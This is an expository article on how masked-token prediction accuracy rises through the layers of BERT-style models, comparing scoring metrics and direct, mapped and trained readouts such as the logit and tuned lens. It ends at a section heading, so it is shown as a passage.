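# How masked-token prediction accuracy develops through the layers of BERT-style language models

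## What masked-token prediction is and how its accuracy is counted

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words that remain. This exercise derives from the Cloze task, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, the best-known model of this kind, which they trained at Google on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

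BERT is a transformer, a model that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and revises those numbers in a series of steps called blocks. The blocks share a design but have different weights. The model itself guesses the masked tokens only after the last block, but researchers can extract guesses from any earlier point, and these generally get better with depth. Some researchers have taken this improvement as evidence about where in the model it builds its representation of the text. How strong that evidence is depends on what information the model has about each masked token and on which of several methods researchers use to count correct answers.

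### One sentence through the model

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) follows the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to [MASK] the din of her city", where the hidden word is "escape". [MASK] is a special vocabulary entry that stands in for a hidden word.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the lower-case English version of BERT. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. BERT's training hides tokens without regard to word boundaries, so it may hide only "##less" and leave "flight" visible, which is much easier to fill in than the whole word.

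The model looks up a vector for each token, which is 768 numbers long in the smaller of the two original BERT models. It adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence and another for whether the token belongs to the first or second passage. The normalised sum is the token's hidden state at layer 0, the embedding layer.

From there the hidden states go through the blocks, each of which has two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and in each head the model computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state. As *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) explains, the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight, and the head's output at $i$ is the sum of the values under those weights:

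$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query vector, 64 in BERT, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the prediction for the masked word "escape" can use both "pub" to its left and "din" to its right.

The second part of the block, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Both parts have a residual connection around them, which means that the model adds a part's output to its input instead of throwing the input away. BERT then normalises the sum, that is, rescales it to a standard mean and spread. With $h^{\ell}$ for the hidden states after block $\ell$:

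$$u = \operatorname{LN}\!\big(h^{\ell-1} + \operatorname{Attn}(h^{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h^{\ell} = \operatorname{LN}\!\big(u + \operatorname{FFN}(u)\big)$$

A hidden state has the same number of dimensions at every depth, and each block adds an update to the state it receives. Researchers can therefore try to read a prediction from a middle layer, although BERT's training doesn't require middle layers to be readable in this way.

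What remains is the prediction head, which turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write BERT's head, for a hidden state $x$ at a [MASK], as

$$x' = \operatorname{GELU}(x W_{\mathrm{FC}} + b_{\mathrm{FC}}), \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\big(\operatorname{LN}(x')\, W_{\mathrm{emb}} + b_{\mathrm{last}}\big)$$

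The first step is a dense transform, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a smooth nonlinear function (GELU). The normalisation LN also adds a learned shift, $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ is the same table of token vectors that the model used at the input, which is called weight tying. A token's score is the dot product of the transformed state with that token's input vector, plus that token's bias from $b_{\mathrm{last}}$. The model predicts the token with the highest score.

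This head pushes predictions towards common words. Kobayashi and colleagues removed its biases one at a time and compared BERT's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training text, using a divergence that is zero when the two match. For the smaller BERT, the divergence was 0.20 with all the biases in place and 0.39 without the shift $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$; removing either of the other biases raised it only to 0.22 or 0.23. The hidden states just before the shift were almost at right angles to it, so the preference for common words that it adds seems to come from the head rather than the blocks. Feeding an early hidden state into this head adds the same preference, so some correct predictions of "the" may be due more to the head than to the layer.

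### Model sizes

Devlin and colleagues released BERT in two sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 340 million. Much of the detailed work on accuracy by layer uses a smaller related model, BERT-6, which has the same width as BERT-base and half as many layers. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied BERT-6 with inputs of 128 tokens in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*. Their fully trained BERT-6 is DistilBERT, a public model trained partly to imitate BERT. They also trained their own versions on small samples of Wikipedia.

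Warner, Chaffin and colleagues introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* at the end of 2024. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes it as the de facto basis for language-specific encoders. *NeoMME* (2026) groups ModernBERT with EuroBERT, the multilingual mmBERT and Ettin in the updated BERT family. Ettin is a set of masked encoders matched to left-to-right models for comparison.

| Model | Blocks | Numbers per hidden state | Heads per block |
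|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-6 | 6 | 768 | 12 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| ModernBERT-base | 22 | 768 | 12 |
| ModernBERT-large | 28 | 1,024 | 16 |

Deeper models predict masked tokens better. Devlin and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for each masked token. At the same width, perplexity fell from 5.84 with three blocks to 4.68 with six and 3.99 with twelve. But these were separate models, each trained from scratch with the prediction head on top of its last block. The sixth block of BERT-base did not feed a prediction head directly during training, so its output may be a poor guide to what a six-block model can do, and vice versa.

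### What the model sees at a gap

During training, BERT's data generator selects 15% of token positions at random. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy". If "hairy" is selected, the model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. The correct output is "hairy" in all three cases, and only selected positions count towards the training loss. A full input of 128 tokens has about 19 selected positions, of which about 15 contain [MASK], two contain a random token, and two are unchanged.

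BERT uses this mixture because [MASK] never appears when people later adapt the model to a practical task. A model trained to predict only at [MASK] might not learn to represent ordinary tokens well. With the mixture, the input doesn't show which visible tokens will be scored or which have been replaced, so the model has to keep a context-based representation of every token. The gain looks modest. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Devlin and colleagues got 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with [MASK] every time. When they froze the model and used its hidden states to tag names in text, the mixture raised the F1 score from 94.0 to 94.9.

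In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), Wettig, Gao and colleagues later found that models usually did worse with the 80/10/10 rule than with plain masking. They also found that masking 15% of tokens was too little for large models, which did best at around 40%. ModernBERT masks 30%.

The main consequence of the rule for measuring accuracy is that "masked-token prediction" covers two rather different problems. At a visible position, the model receives a real token instead of [MASK]. That token is the right answer at about half of the selected visible positions, so always copying it gives about 50% accuracy there.

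The vector for [MASK] is a single row of the embedding table, the same at every masked position in every text, and as Hoover and colleagues point out, it contains no information about the missing word. At layer 0, two masked positions in BERT can differ only in their position and passage vectors. In ModernBERT they do not differ at all, because position enters through the attention step rather than at the input. Any readout from layer 0 must therefore give the same answer for every masked token at a given place in the sequence, and the best answer is the token that is most common there. A more specific prediction needs information from other positions, and attention is the only part of a block that can bring it in.

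Hoover and colleagues masked the word "escape" in a sentence and searched a reference text, *The Wizard of Oz*, for the hidden states most similar to the one at the gap. At an early layer, the closest matches were punctuation and determiners, and the gap attended most strongly to itself. By layer 6, in the tool's numbering, the matches were clearly verbs. This is one sentence and one novel, so the layer number means little, but the architecture explains why the gap starts with no information about the missing word.

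If a token is left unchanged, the answer is already present at layer 0, so a test that includes such tokens will show some accuracy there before any block has run.

### Accuracy over occurrences and accuracy per token

The simplest score, accuracy over occurrences, is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of positions tested. Since ordinary text constantly repeats a small set of words, this score mostly reflects how well the model predicts common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma.

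Tzach and colleagues instead score each vocabulary token separately. If a token $v$ comes up $n_v$ times in the test and the model gets it right $c_v$ times, its accuracy per token, or APT, is $c_v / n_v$. Mean APT is the plain average over the set $V$ of tokens tested:

$$\text{occurrence accuracy} = \frac{\sum_v c_v}{\sum_v n_v}, \qquad \text{mean APT} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \frac{c_v}{n_v}$$

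Suppose a test has only two tokens. "The" occurs 90 times and the model predicts it correctly 80 times, while "biologist" occurs 10 times and the model predicts it correctly once. Accuracy over all occurrences is 81%. The APT is 88.9% for "the" and 10% for "biologist", so mean APT is about 49%. One more correct prediction of either token would raise occurrence accuracy by one point, but it would raise mean APT by five points if the token were "biologist" and by only about half a point if it were "the".

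A model that answered "the" at every gap would score 90% over occurrences in this toy test, higher than the model that has learned something about biologists. Over a full vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, its mean APT would be only 1/30,522, the same as random guessing, because it would score 100% on one token and zero on all the others.

Giving rare tokens equal weight adds noise, because a token that occurs only twice in the test text can hardly have a reliable APT. To reduce this noise, Tzach and colleagues ran their test set of 90,000 paragraphs through the model about 30 times, with a fresh random selection of positions each time. At a 15% selection rate, a token with two occurrences then gets about nine tests. This reduces the noise from random selection, but all the tests use the same two sentences, so the token's APT still depends on which sentences happened to be in the test set.

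The average also depends on which tokens are included. Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, report an average APT of about 0.36 for a head they trained on the attention output of BERT-6's last block. That average covers only the 23,188 or so tokens that the model predicted correctly at least once. Their test set contained 28,273 tokens, and counting the remaining five thousand or so as zero would lower the average to about 0.30.

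APT also ignores false alarms. It records how many of the "biologist" gaps the model filled with "biologist", but not how often the model answered "biologist" where another word belonged. In an extreme case, Rosner and colleagues disabled all but one of the 768 numbers feeding their head. The model could still name about 3.7 tokens on average, with a respectable-looking APT of 0.405 for those few, but it gave the same handful of answers at nearly every gap, and only about 3% of those answers were right. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which applies BERT to chemistry, instead uses the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. It then weights each token's F1 by the token's frequency, so common tokens again dominate the result.

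Test conditions also differ between studies. Tzach and colleagues pool masked, replaced and unchanged positions in one APT. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) uses a corpus of web reviews and hides one token at a time, always with [MASK], leaving the rest of the sentence intact. The amount of context makes a large difference. The models that Wettig and colleagues trained at 15% masking had a perplexity of 17.7, while those trained at 40% had 69.4. Accuracies of 50% in one study and 40% in another may therefore not show which model is better.

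### The true word and the model's final answer

All the scores so far compare a guess with the original word. This standard is strict because many gaps have several good answers. For the masked word "escape", Hoover and colleagues list "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe" among BERT's last-layer candidates. "Hear" would make a good sentence but would count as an error.

Some studies instead compare an earlier layer's prediction with the model's own final prediction. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the top token read from an earlier layer is among the $k$ most probable tokens at the last layer, and calls the result Precision@$k$. This score does not depend on the word in the original text. It is always 100% at the last layer, where the model is compared with itself, even if the model predicts every masked token incorrectly.

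A middle layer can predict the hidden word correctly and still fail Precision@1, as a customer review used by Aoyama and Schneider shows. The review said that a firm "fixed my garage doors". With "garage" hidden, BERT-base's last layer ranked "car" first and "garage" second. Precision@1 compares a middle layer's prediction with the last layer's first choice, so a middle layer that predicted "garage" would fail, while one that wrongly predicted "car" would pass. Both would pass at $k = 5$.

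## Three ways to read a prediction from a middle layer

To score a middle layer's guess, researchers must first produce one from the layer's hidden state. They can feed the state directly into the model's own prediction head, convert it first into something closer to what the head normally receives, or train a new head for that layer. In the early layers of BERT-large, one of these methods scores close to zero while another reaches 52%.

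### The direct readout

The direct readout skips all the remaining blocks. If $\operatorname{head}$ stands for BERT's whole prediction head, from the dense transform to the softmax, the guess at layer $\ell$ comes from

$$p^{\ell}_{\text{direct}} = \operatorname{head}(h^{\ell})$$

This method is better known as the logit lens. A logit is a token's score before the softmax. The name comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist about GPT-2, which predicts each next token from the tokens to its left. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, guesses from early blocks were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. Later guesses converged on the model's final answer, often well before the last block. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later blocks changed it to "autoregressive". The final answer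 may still be wrong. After "model with 175", the guess moved from "million" to a comma, although the true word was "billion".

It isn't obvious that this should work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate all its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the output table would no longer fit the middle layers. Such rotations are unlikely because residual connections make it easy for a block to leave most of the state unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

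Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put the assumption in a formula. In many transformers, the last hidden state is an earlier one plus everything that the later blocks add:

$$h^{L} = h^{\ell} + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} F_m$$

where $F_m$ is the update from block $m$. The direct readout sets the whole sum to zero. That is a reasonable simplification if the later updates are small or average out, and a poor one if the head has come to rely on them.

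BERT fits this picture less well than GPT-2. The formula holds for models that normalise the input to each part of a block but not the running sum, and Belrose and colleagues designed their method mainly for those models. BERT normalises the running sum twice in every block, so its last state is not simply an early state plus later updates. BERT's head also starts with a dense transform, which GPT-2 lacks and which was trained only on last-layer states.

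The direct readout measures what the model's own prediction head can use from a layer's unmodified output. A high score is strong evidence that the layer contains the information needed for the prediction, because the method involves no additional training. A low score could mean that the layer lacks this information or that the head can't use it.

### The mapped readout

Yom Din and colleagues keep the model's head but first convert the early state into a stand-in for the last one. They run many sentences through the model, pick one random position in each, and record the hidden state there after every layer. In BERT they replace the chosen token with [MASK] first, so all the recorded states come from masked positions. They then use linear regression to find the matrix that best turns layer-$\ell$ states into last-layer states:

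$$A_\ell = \arg\min_{A} \sum_{s} \big\lVert h^{\ell}_{s} A - h^{L}_{s} \big\rVert^2, \qquad p^{\ell}_{\text{mapped}} = \operatorname{head}(h^{\ell} A_\ell)$$

Here $s$ runs over the sentences. The matrix is the same for every sentence and every missing word. It acts on one position at a time, so it cannot use information from the rest of the sentence. If a mapped readout recovers something specific about the missing word, earlier attention steps must already have brought that information to the missing word's position.

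The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed at about the same time, adds a constant shift $b_\ell$ and uses a different training target. Instead of matching the last hidden state, it matches the model's final probabilities:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \operatorname{head}(h^{L}) \,\big\|\, \operatorname{head}(h^{\ell} A_\ell + b_\ell) \big) \Big]$$

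The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The shift makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix for changes in how the layers arrange their information. Least squares penalises errors in every coordinate of the hidden state, including those that hardly affect the output, whereas the tuned lens penalises only errors that change the predicted probabilities. But least squares needs much less computation.

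Both versions measure what a linear conversion can recover in a form the model's own head can use. Neither uses the true word as a training target, so training does not directly reward either version for predicting better than the model does.

### The trained readout

The most permissive method freezes the model and trains a new head on a chosen layer, with the masked words as targets. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) did this for each layer of BERT-base in *BERTnesia*. They considered the original head unsuitable for the other layers because it was trained only on last-layer states. Each new head had the same design as the original, with about 24 million parameters. They trained the heads on Wikipedia passages with 15% of the tokens masked, then tested them on factual sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]."

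The share of correct answers rose steadily up to layer 8 and steeply after it. Most of these answers are names and other content words, so the curve is weak evidence of how early a model can predict "the" or a comma. In the early and middle layers, new heads that started from random weights did not perform significantly differently from those that started from the original head's weights, but they did worse in the last few layers. The original head's learned weights were apparently of little use for reading early states.

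For BERT, the three readouts are closely related. The head begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{FC}}$, and a mapped readout only changes that matrix:

$$(h^{\ell} A_\ell)\, W_{\mathrm{FC}} + b_{\mathrm{FC}} = h^{\ell}\, (A_\ell W_{\mathrm{FC}}) + b_{\mathrm{FC}}$$

A trained head of the same design can therefore reproduce any mapped readout exactly. It can also reproduce the tuned lens, because the lens's shift can go into $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$. With unlimited data and perfect training, the trained readout should predict the true word at least as well as the others. Real training can fall short of this. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new output table took considerably more training steps and larger batches than learning a conversion, and often gave worse perplexity.

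| Readout | What researchers fit | Fitted numbers per layer of BERT-base | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 0 | What the model's own head can use as it is |
| Mapped, by least squares | A matrix, to match the last hidden state | About 590,000 | What a linear conversion can recover |
| Mapped, by tuned lens | A matrix and a shift, to match the final probabilities | About 590,000 | What a linear conversion can recover |
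| Trained | A whole head, to name the hidden word | About 24 million | What a new classifier can extract |

### Direct and mapped readouts of BERT-large

Yom Din and colleagues compared the direct and mapped readouts on the 24-block BERT-large. They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 others, always at a masked position.

The first test measured how well a state from one layer could stand in for a state from a later one, using $r^2$ averaged over the coordinates of the hidden state. This score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a method that always guesses the average, and negative for anything worse. The fitted matrices gave a better match than the unchanged early state for every pair of layers. Using the early state unchanged failed completely for most pairs in BERT, and the gap between the two methods was wider than in GPT-2. BERT's blocks evidently change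 the hidden state a great deal, but a single matrix can reproduce part of the change.

The predictions showed the same contrast. Yom Din and colleagues scored them by Precision@$k$, which compares them with the last layer's top $k$ tokens, for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. In the first ten layers, the direct readout scored close to zero for all three values of $k$, while the mapped readout scored between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and $k$. At most layers, the mapped readout's Precision@1 was more than 17 points higher than the direct readout's.

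One of the test sentences was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]". These are the five highest-ranked tokens from each readout:

| Layer | Direct readout | Mapped readout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement, ##ostal, ##com | time, it, her, them, work |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors, cycling, pennsylvania | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 |
| 24 | september, november, december, august, july | the same |

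At layer 12, halfway through the model, the mapped readout suggests that the gap needs a date, while the direct readout of the same hidden state gives no sign of this. Precision@1 and Precision@5 would both count "2009" as a failure, because the last layer's top five predictions are all months. These scores can therefore understate how much information a middle layer contains about a gap.

Yom Din and colleagues took 50 news sentences and judged by hand whether the top five tokens from each layer made grammatical sense in the gap. The mapped readout's tokens made sense in 85.4% of cases, and the direct readout's in 52.8%. The direct readout had more plausible tokens in fewer than 4.3% of the 1,250 comparisons. These averages cover all 25 layers, including the last, where the two methods are identical. The test is lenient, since a grammatical word can still be a poor guess.

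The matrices don't seem to depend much on the kind of text used to fit them. Swapping the matrices fitted on Wikipedia with those fitted on news changed BERT's Precision@1 by about 1% or less on average.

The 8% to 52% range should be compared with the score of a fixed answer rather than with zero. At layer 0, a mapped readout must give nearly the same answer at every gap, and that answer will sometimes match the model's final guess. Suppose the last layer ranks "the" first at 6% of gaps. A readout that always answers "the" then has a Precision@1 of 6%, and its Precision@10 is higher because "the" is among the ten best candidates at many other gaps. This effect could account for some of the score in the first layers, but it is a less likely explanation in later ones. Yom Din and colleagues report that over 25% of predictions already appear from layer 3 onwards. At layer 12, the mapped readout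 produced a list of years for one sentence and "be", "please" and "help" for another, which a readout with a fixed answer would not do.

### A direct readout that rises from the low layers

Aoyama and Schneider got a very different result with the direct readout on the 12-block BERT-base, where the share of correctly predicted words rose roughly linearly from the low layers to the top. They masked each of 55,590 tokens in turn and read a prediction from the embedding layer and from every block.

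They summarise the curve with an expected layer, which is the average layer number weighted by how much accuracy each layer adds. If $S_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$, then

$$\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}, \qquad \bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \Delta_\ell}$$

The expected layer was 5.22 for all words together, though it varied widely between word classes. This is hard to reconcile with the results for BERT-large, where the direct readout's accuracy stayed near zero for ten of 24 blocks, equivalent to five of 12 in BERT-base. If accuracy in BERT-base had been flat up to layer 5 and then risen, the expected layer would have been at least 6.

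The guesses also look different. In a review saying that one person's knowledge of the market "made [MASK] feel secure" (the hidden word was "us"), the direct readout at layer 3 gave "to", "a", "him", "me" and "them". All five are common words, and "him", "me" and "them" fit the sentence. The mapped readout gave similar guesses at layer 4 of BERT-large, where the direct readout gave "fellowship" and "employment".

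Differences in scoring can hardly explain so large a gap between the results. Aoyama and Schneider compared guesses with the true word, while Yom Din and colleagues compared them with the model's final answer. If an early layer predicted the true word at 20% of masked positions but had a Precision@10 near zero, the true word would have to be missing from the last layer's ten best candidates at almost all of those positions. The model would have to predict the right word early and then drop it nearly every time, while becoming more accurate overall. Early correct guesses are also likely to be easy ones, which the last layer should get right too.

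The choice of text probably doesn't explain the difference either. One team used web reviews and the other mostly Wikipedia, but switching from Wikipedia to news changed BERT's average Precision@1 by only 1.4%. Both teams chose positions regardless of word class, so common function words should make up a large share of both tests.

Model size is a better candidate. Yom Din and colleagues repeated their test on BERT-base, using the same lower-case version as Aoyama and Schneider. The mapped readout again did substantially better than the direct one in the middle layers. But when they plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves for the two BERT sizes differed, while those for four sizes of GPT-2 largely overlapped. Size, or something that varies with it, therefore seems to affect these readings in BERT.

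Newer masked models provide similar evidence. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the direct readout to four diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in or correcting tokens over many steps. Agreement with the final output grew gradually through the layers in the two small models, MDLM and SEDD, but jumped at particular layers in the two large ones, DREAM and LLaDA. These models differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

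Model size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Yom Din and colleagues describe the trends in BERT-base as the same as in BERT-large. The two teams may also have applied BERT's head differently. The head has several parts, and passing a middle state through all of them gives different guesses from multiplying it by the token table alone. Computing both scores on both models with the same code would be an easy way to check. Until then, the steady rise in BERT-base is weak evidence about how other BERT models behave under a direct readout, and the flat start in BERT-large is weak evidence that its early layers hold nothing useful.

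### When a low direct score misleads

Aoyama and Schneider warn that low accuracy in a middle layer does not necessarily mean the knowledge is absent, since only the last layer was trained for the task. In the shoulder-surgery example, the model had information about the date in a form that its own head could not yet use.

The same thing happens in current masked models. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the direct readout to the 32-block LLaDA-8B. They excluded [MASK] from the possible predictions and compared the rest with the model's final text. Early layers predicted tokens poorly and late layers did much better, at both masked and visible positions. The test used only ten maths problems, so the general trend is more reliable than the result for any single layer.

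Yet the hidden states in LLaDA change smoothly. Zhong and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.930 between neighbouring layers, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Small turns can still add up to a large one. If every layer turned the state in a new direction with a cosine of 0.93, the similarity to the starting state would fall to $0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$ after ten layers and to about 0.11 after 31. Real layers need not turn the state so independently, but this shows why high similarity between neighbours doesn't guarantee that the head can decode an early state.

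Belrose and colleagues documented several other problems with the direct readout in left-to-right models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess at more than half of the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout was biased at most layers, with an average prediction that differed from the model's final average by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A few coordinates with extreme values, unevenly spread over the layers, can also distort the reading. The tuned lens had much less bias and lower perplexity.

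Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show how much the choice of readout can change the conclusions. They sorted the top guesses of four left-to-right models by how common the guessed token was in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top guess was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the last layer. With the direct readout, most early guesses were tokens outside the thousand most common. A researcher would therefore conclude from the tuned lens that the model starts from common words, and from the direct readout that it starts from rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rare guesses to the failure of the direct readout. Their explanation is convincing, since most of the vocabulary consists of rare tokens and a reading close to noise will usually land on one.

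How much a learned linear lens improves on direct decoding depends on the layer. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), direct decoding of the middle layers had an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and the lens raised it to 0.30 to 0.36. The lens made the computation under study visible six layers earlier, but the deepest layers were readable without it.

How much the choice of readout matters also depends on the question. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when openly available models can help explain closed ones, and its readings compare only two answers, one positive and one negative. Replacing the direct readout with a tuned lens did not significantly change its results, but this check was exploratory, with one training run and 100 test prompts. Choosing between two labels is also much easier than picking one token out of 30,522, so the result is only weak evidence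 that the two readouts would give similar masked-token accuracy.

### When a high fitted score misleads

Fitting a readout solves the problem of unfamiliar coordinates, but some of the score may then come from the readout itself. In the simplest case, the readout learns which tokens are common. If the hidden state contains nothing useful, a tuned lens does best by ignoring it and always outputting the average of the model's final predictions.

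A 2026 forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, describes one version of a fitted lens that appeared to beat the direct readout, but whose top five guesses contained only filler such as commas and spaces. Across 60 test prompts, its top guess was always one of nine tokens. This kind of readout can score well on accuracy over occurrences, but it scores very low on mean APT.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the early guesses of common words were an artefact of this sort. They first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token with the average at the last layer, and found a close match. This is weak evidence, since a lens that had learned only the averages would also match. In a stronger test, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer token. "The" was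 still the second most common top guess in the early layers, which makes a pure training artefact less likely, at least for this word.

A trained readout has more capacity to learn word associations of its own. For example, in the review where a firm "fixed my [MASK] doors", an early hidden state at the masked position may contain little more than the fact that the next word is "doors". A new head with 24 million parameters could learn from its own training data that "garage" often comes before "doors", and so predict "garage" from a layer where BERT has not yet made that connection. The score would show that the layer contained the clue, but the head would have supplied part of the prediction.

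Control tasks are the usual way to detect this problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the method, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of classifier a second time with random labels, which have no real connection to the hidden states. They then subtract one accuracy from the other:

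$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A classifier that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only five points. Most of its success could come from memorising, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. A simpler classifier that scores 80% on the real labels and 30% on random ones would be much better evidence.

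This idea needs care with masked words. If researchers gave each token a random new name, so that "garage" became "seven" every time, a trained head could learn the new names as easily as the old ones, and selectivity would be near zero however much information the layer held. It is more useful to compare against a head trained at layer 0, which can use only word frequencies and the position of the gap. Any improvement over that head's score must depend on context that has reached the gap. Barez and colleagues recommend similar baselines that use random representations, and they advise researchers to prefer simple classifiers. None of these comparisons shows whether the model or the new head combined the clues, as in the "garage" example.

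The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so training rewards it less for learning extra facts. There is also some causal evidence that it picks up features the model uses. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the running model. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

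Gupta and colleagues ran a different causal test. They took a hidden state from a model answering a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in later layers. The tuned lens correctly indicated where this change would happen in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B. All these tests used left-to-right models, so they support the method in general more than any particular reading from BERT.

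A layer can also contain information that has nothing to do with the prediction. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture. From the tuned-lens scores of just the "yes" and "no" tokens across the layers, they could recover much of the information about the picture, including properties the question didn't mention. Extracting information from a layer therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

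Barez and colleagues criticise both lenses as correlational. They add that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps, because its training pulls every layer towards the final answer. This could affect a curve of accuracy by layer. If the final prediction is usually a month when the missing word is a date of a certain kind, a mapped readout might show "September" at a layer where the model has computed only that the word is a date.

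The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tries to avoid this by not fitting the final answer at all. It measures how a small change in an early state would change the last states, and averages the result over positions and about a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}} \right], \qquad p^{\ell}_{J} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\big( W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{\ell}) \big)$$

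Here $W_U$ is the output table, and $t'$ runs over position $t$ and all later positions. The matrix has the same size as in a mapped readout but comes from the model's own sensitivities. This method shows which words a state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text, rather than what the model would put in one particular gap. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret.

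## How accuracy rises across the six blocks of BERT-6

The most detailed curve of masked-token accuracy by depth comes from BERT-6 and was measured with a trained readout. Tzach and colleagues trained the model from scratch for 50 passes over 90,000 random Wikipedia paragraphs. At 128 tokens per input, the training text had at most 11.5 million tokens, compared with 3.3 billion words for the original BERT. The small sample made it practical to study every block, and they report similar trends in a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

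To score each block $m$, they froze the embedding layer and the first $m$ blocks and removed everything above them. They then connected the block's 768 outputs to 30,522 new output units, one for each vocabulary token, and trained only these connections, about 23.4 million weights. Unlike the heads that Wallat and colleagues trained on BERT-base, the new layer has no dense transform or nonlinear step. It can only compute weighted sums of the 768 outputs, so it is less able to work out an answer that the first $m$ blocks have not already computed.

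The test used 90,000 paragraphs and the same 80/10/10 mixture of masked, replaced and unchanged tokens as the training. Tzach and colleagues report mean APT for all tokens and for the 50 tokens with the highest APT. The gains in this table are simple subtractions from their averages:

| Block | Mean APT, all tokens | Gain | Mean APT, top 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | | 0.123 | |
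| 1 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 0.366 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.585 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.032 | 0.628 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.025 | 0.682 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.057 | 0.715 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.310 | 0.026 | 0.731 | 0.016 |

Accuracy rises at every block in both columns, but much earlier for the top 50 tokens. After two blocks, they have reached 80% of their final accuracy, compared with 55% for the average over all tokens.

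### Gain per block and the expected layer

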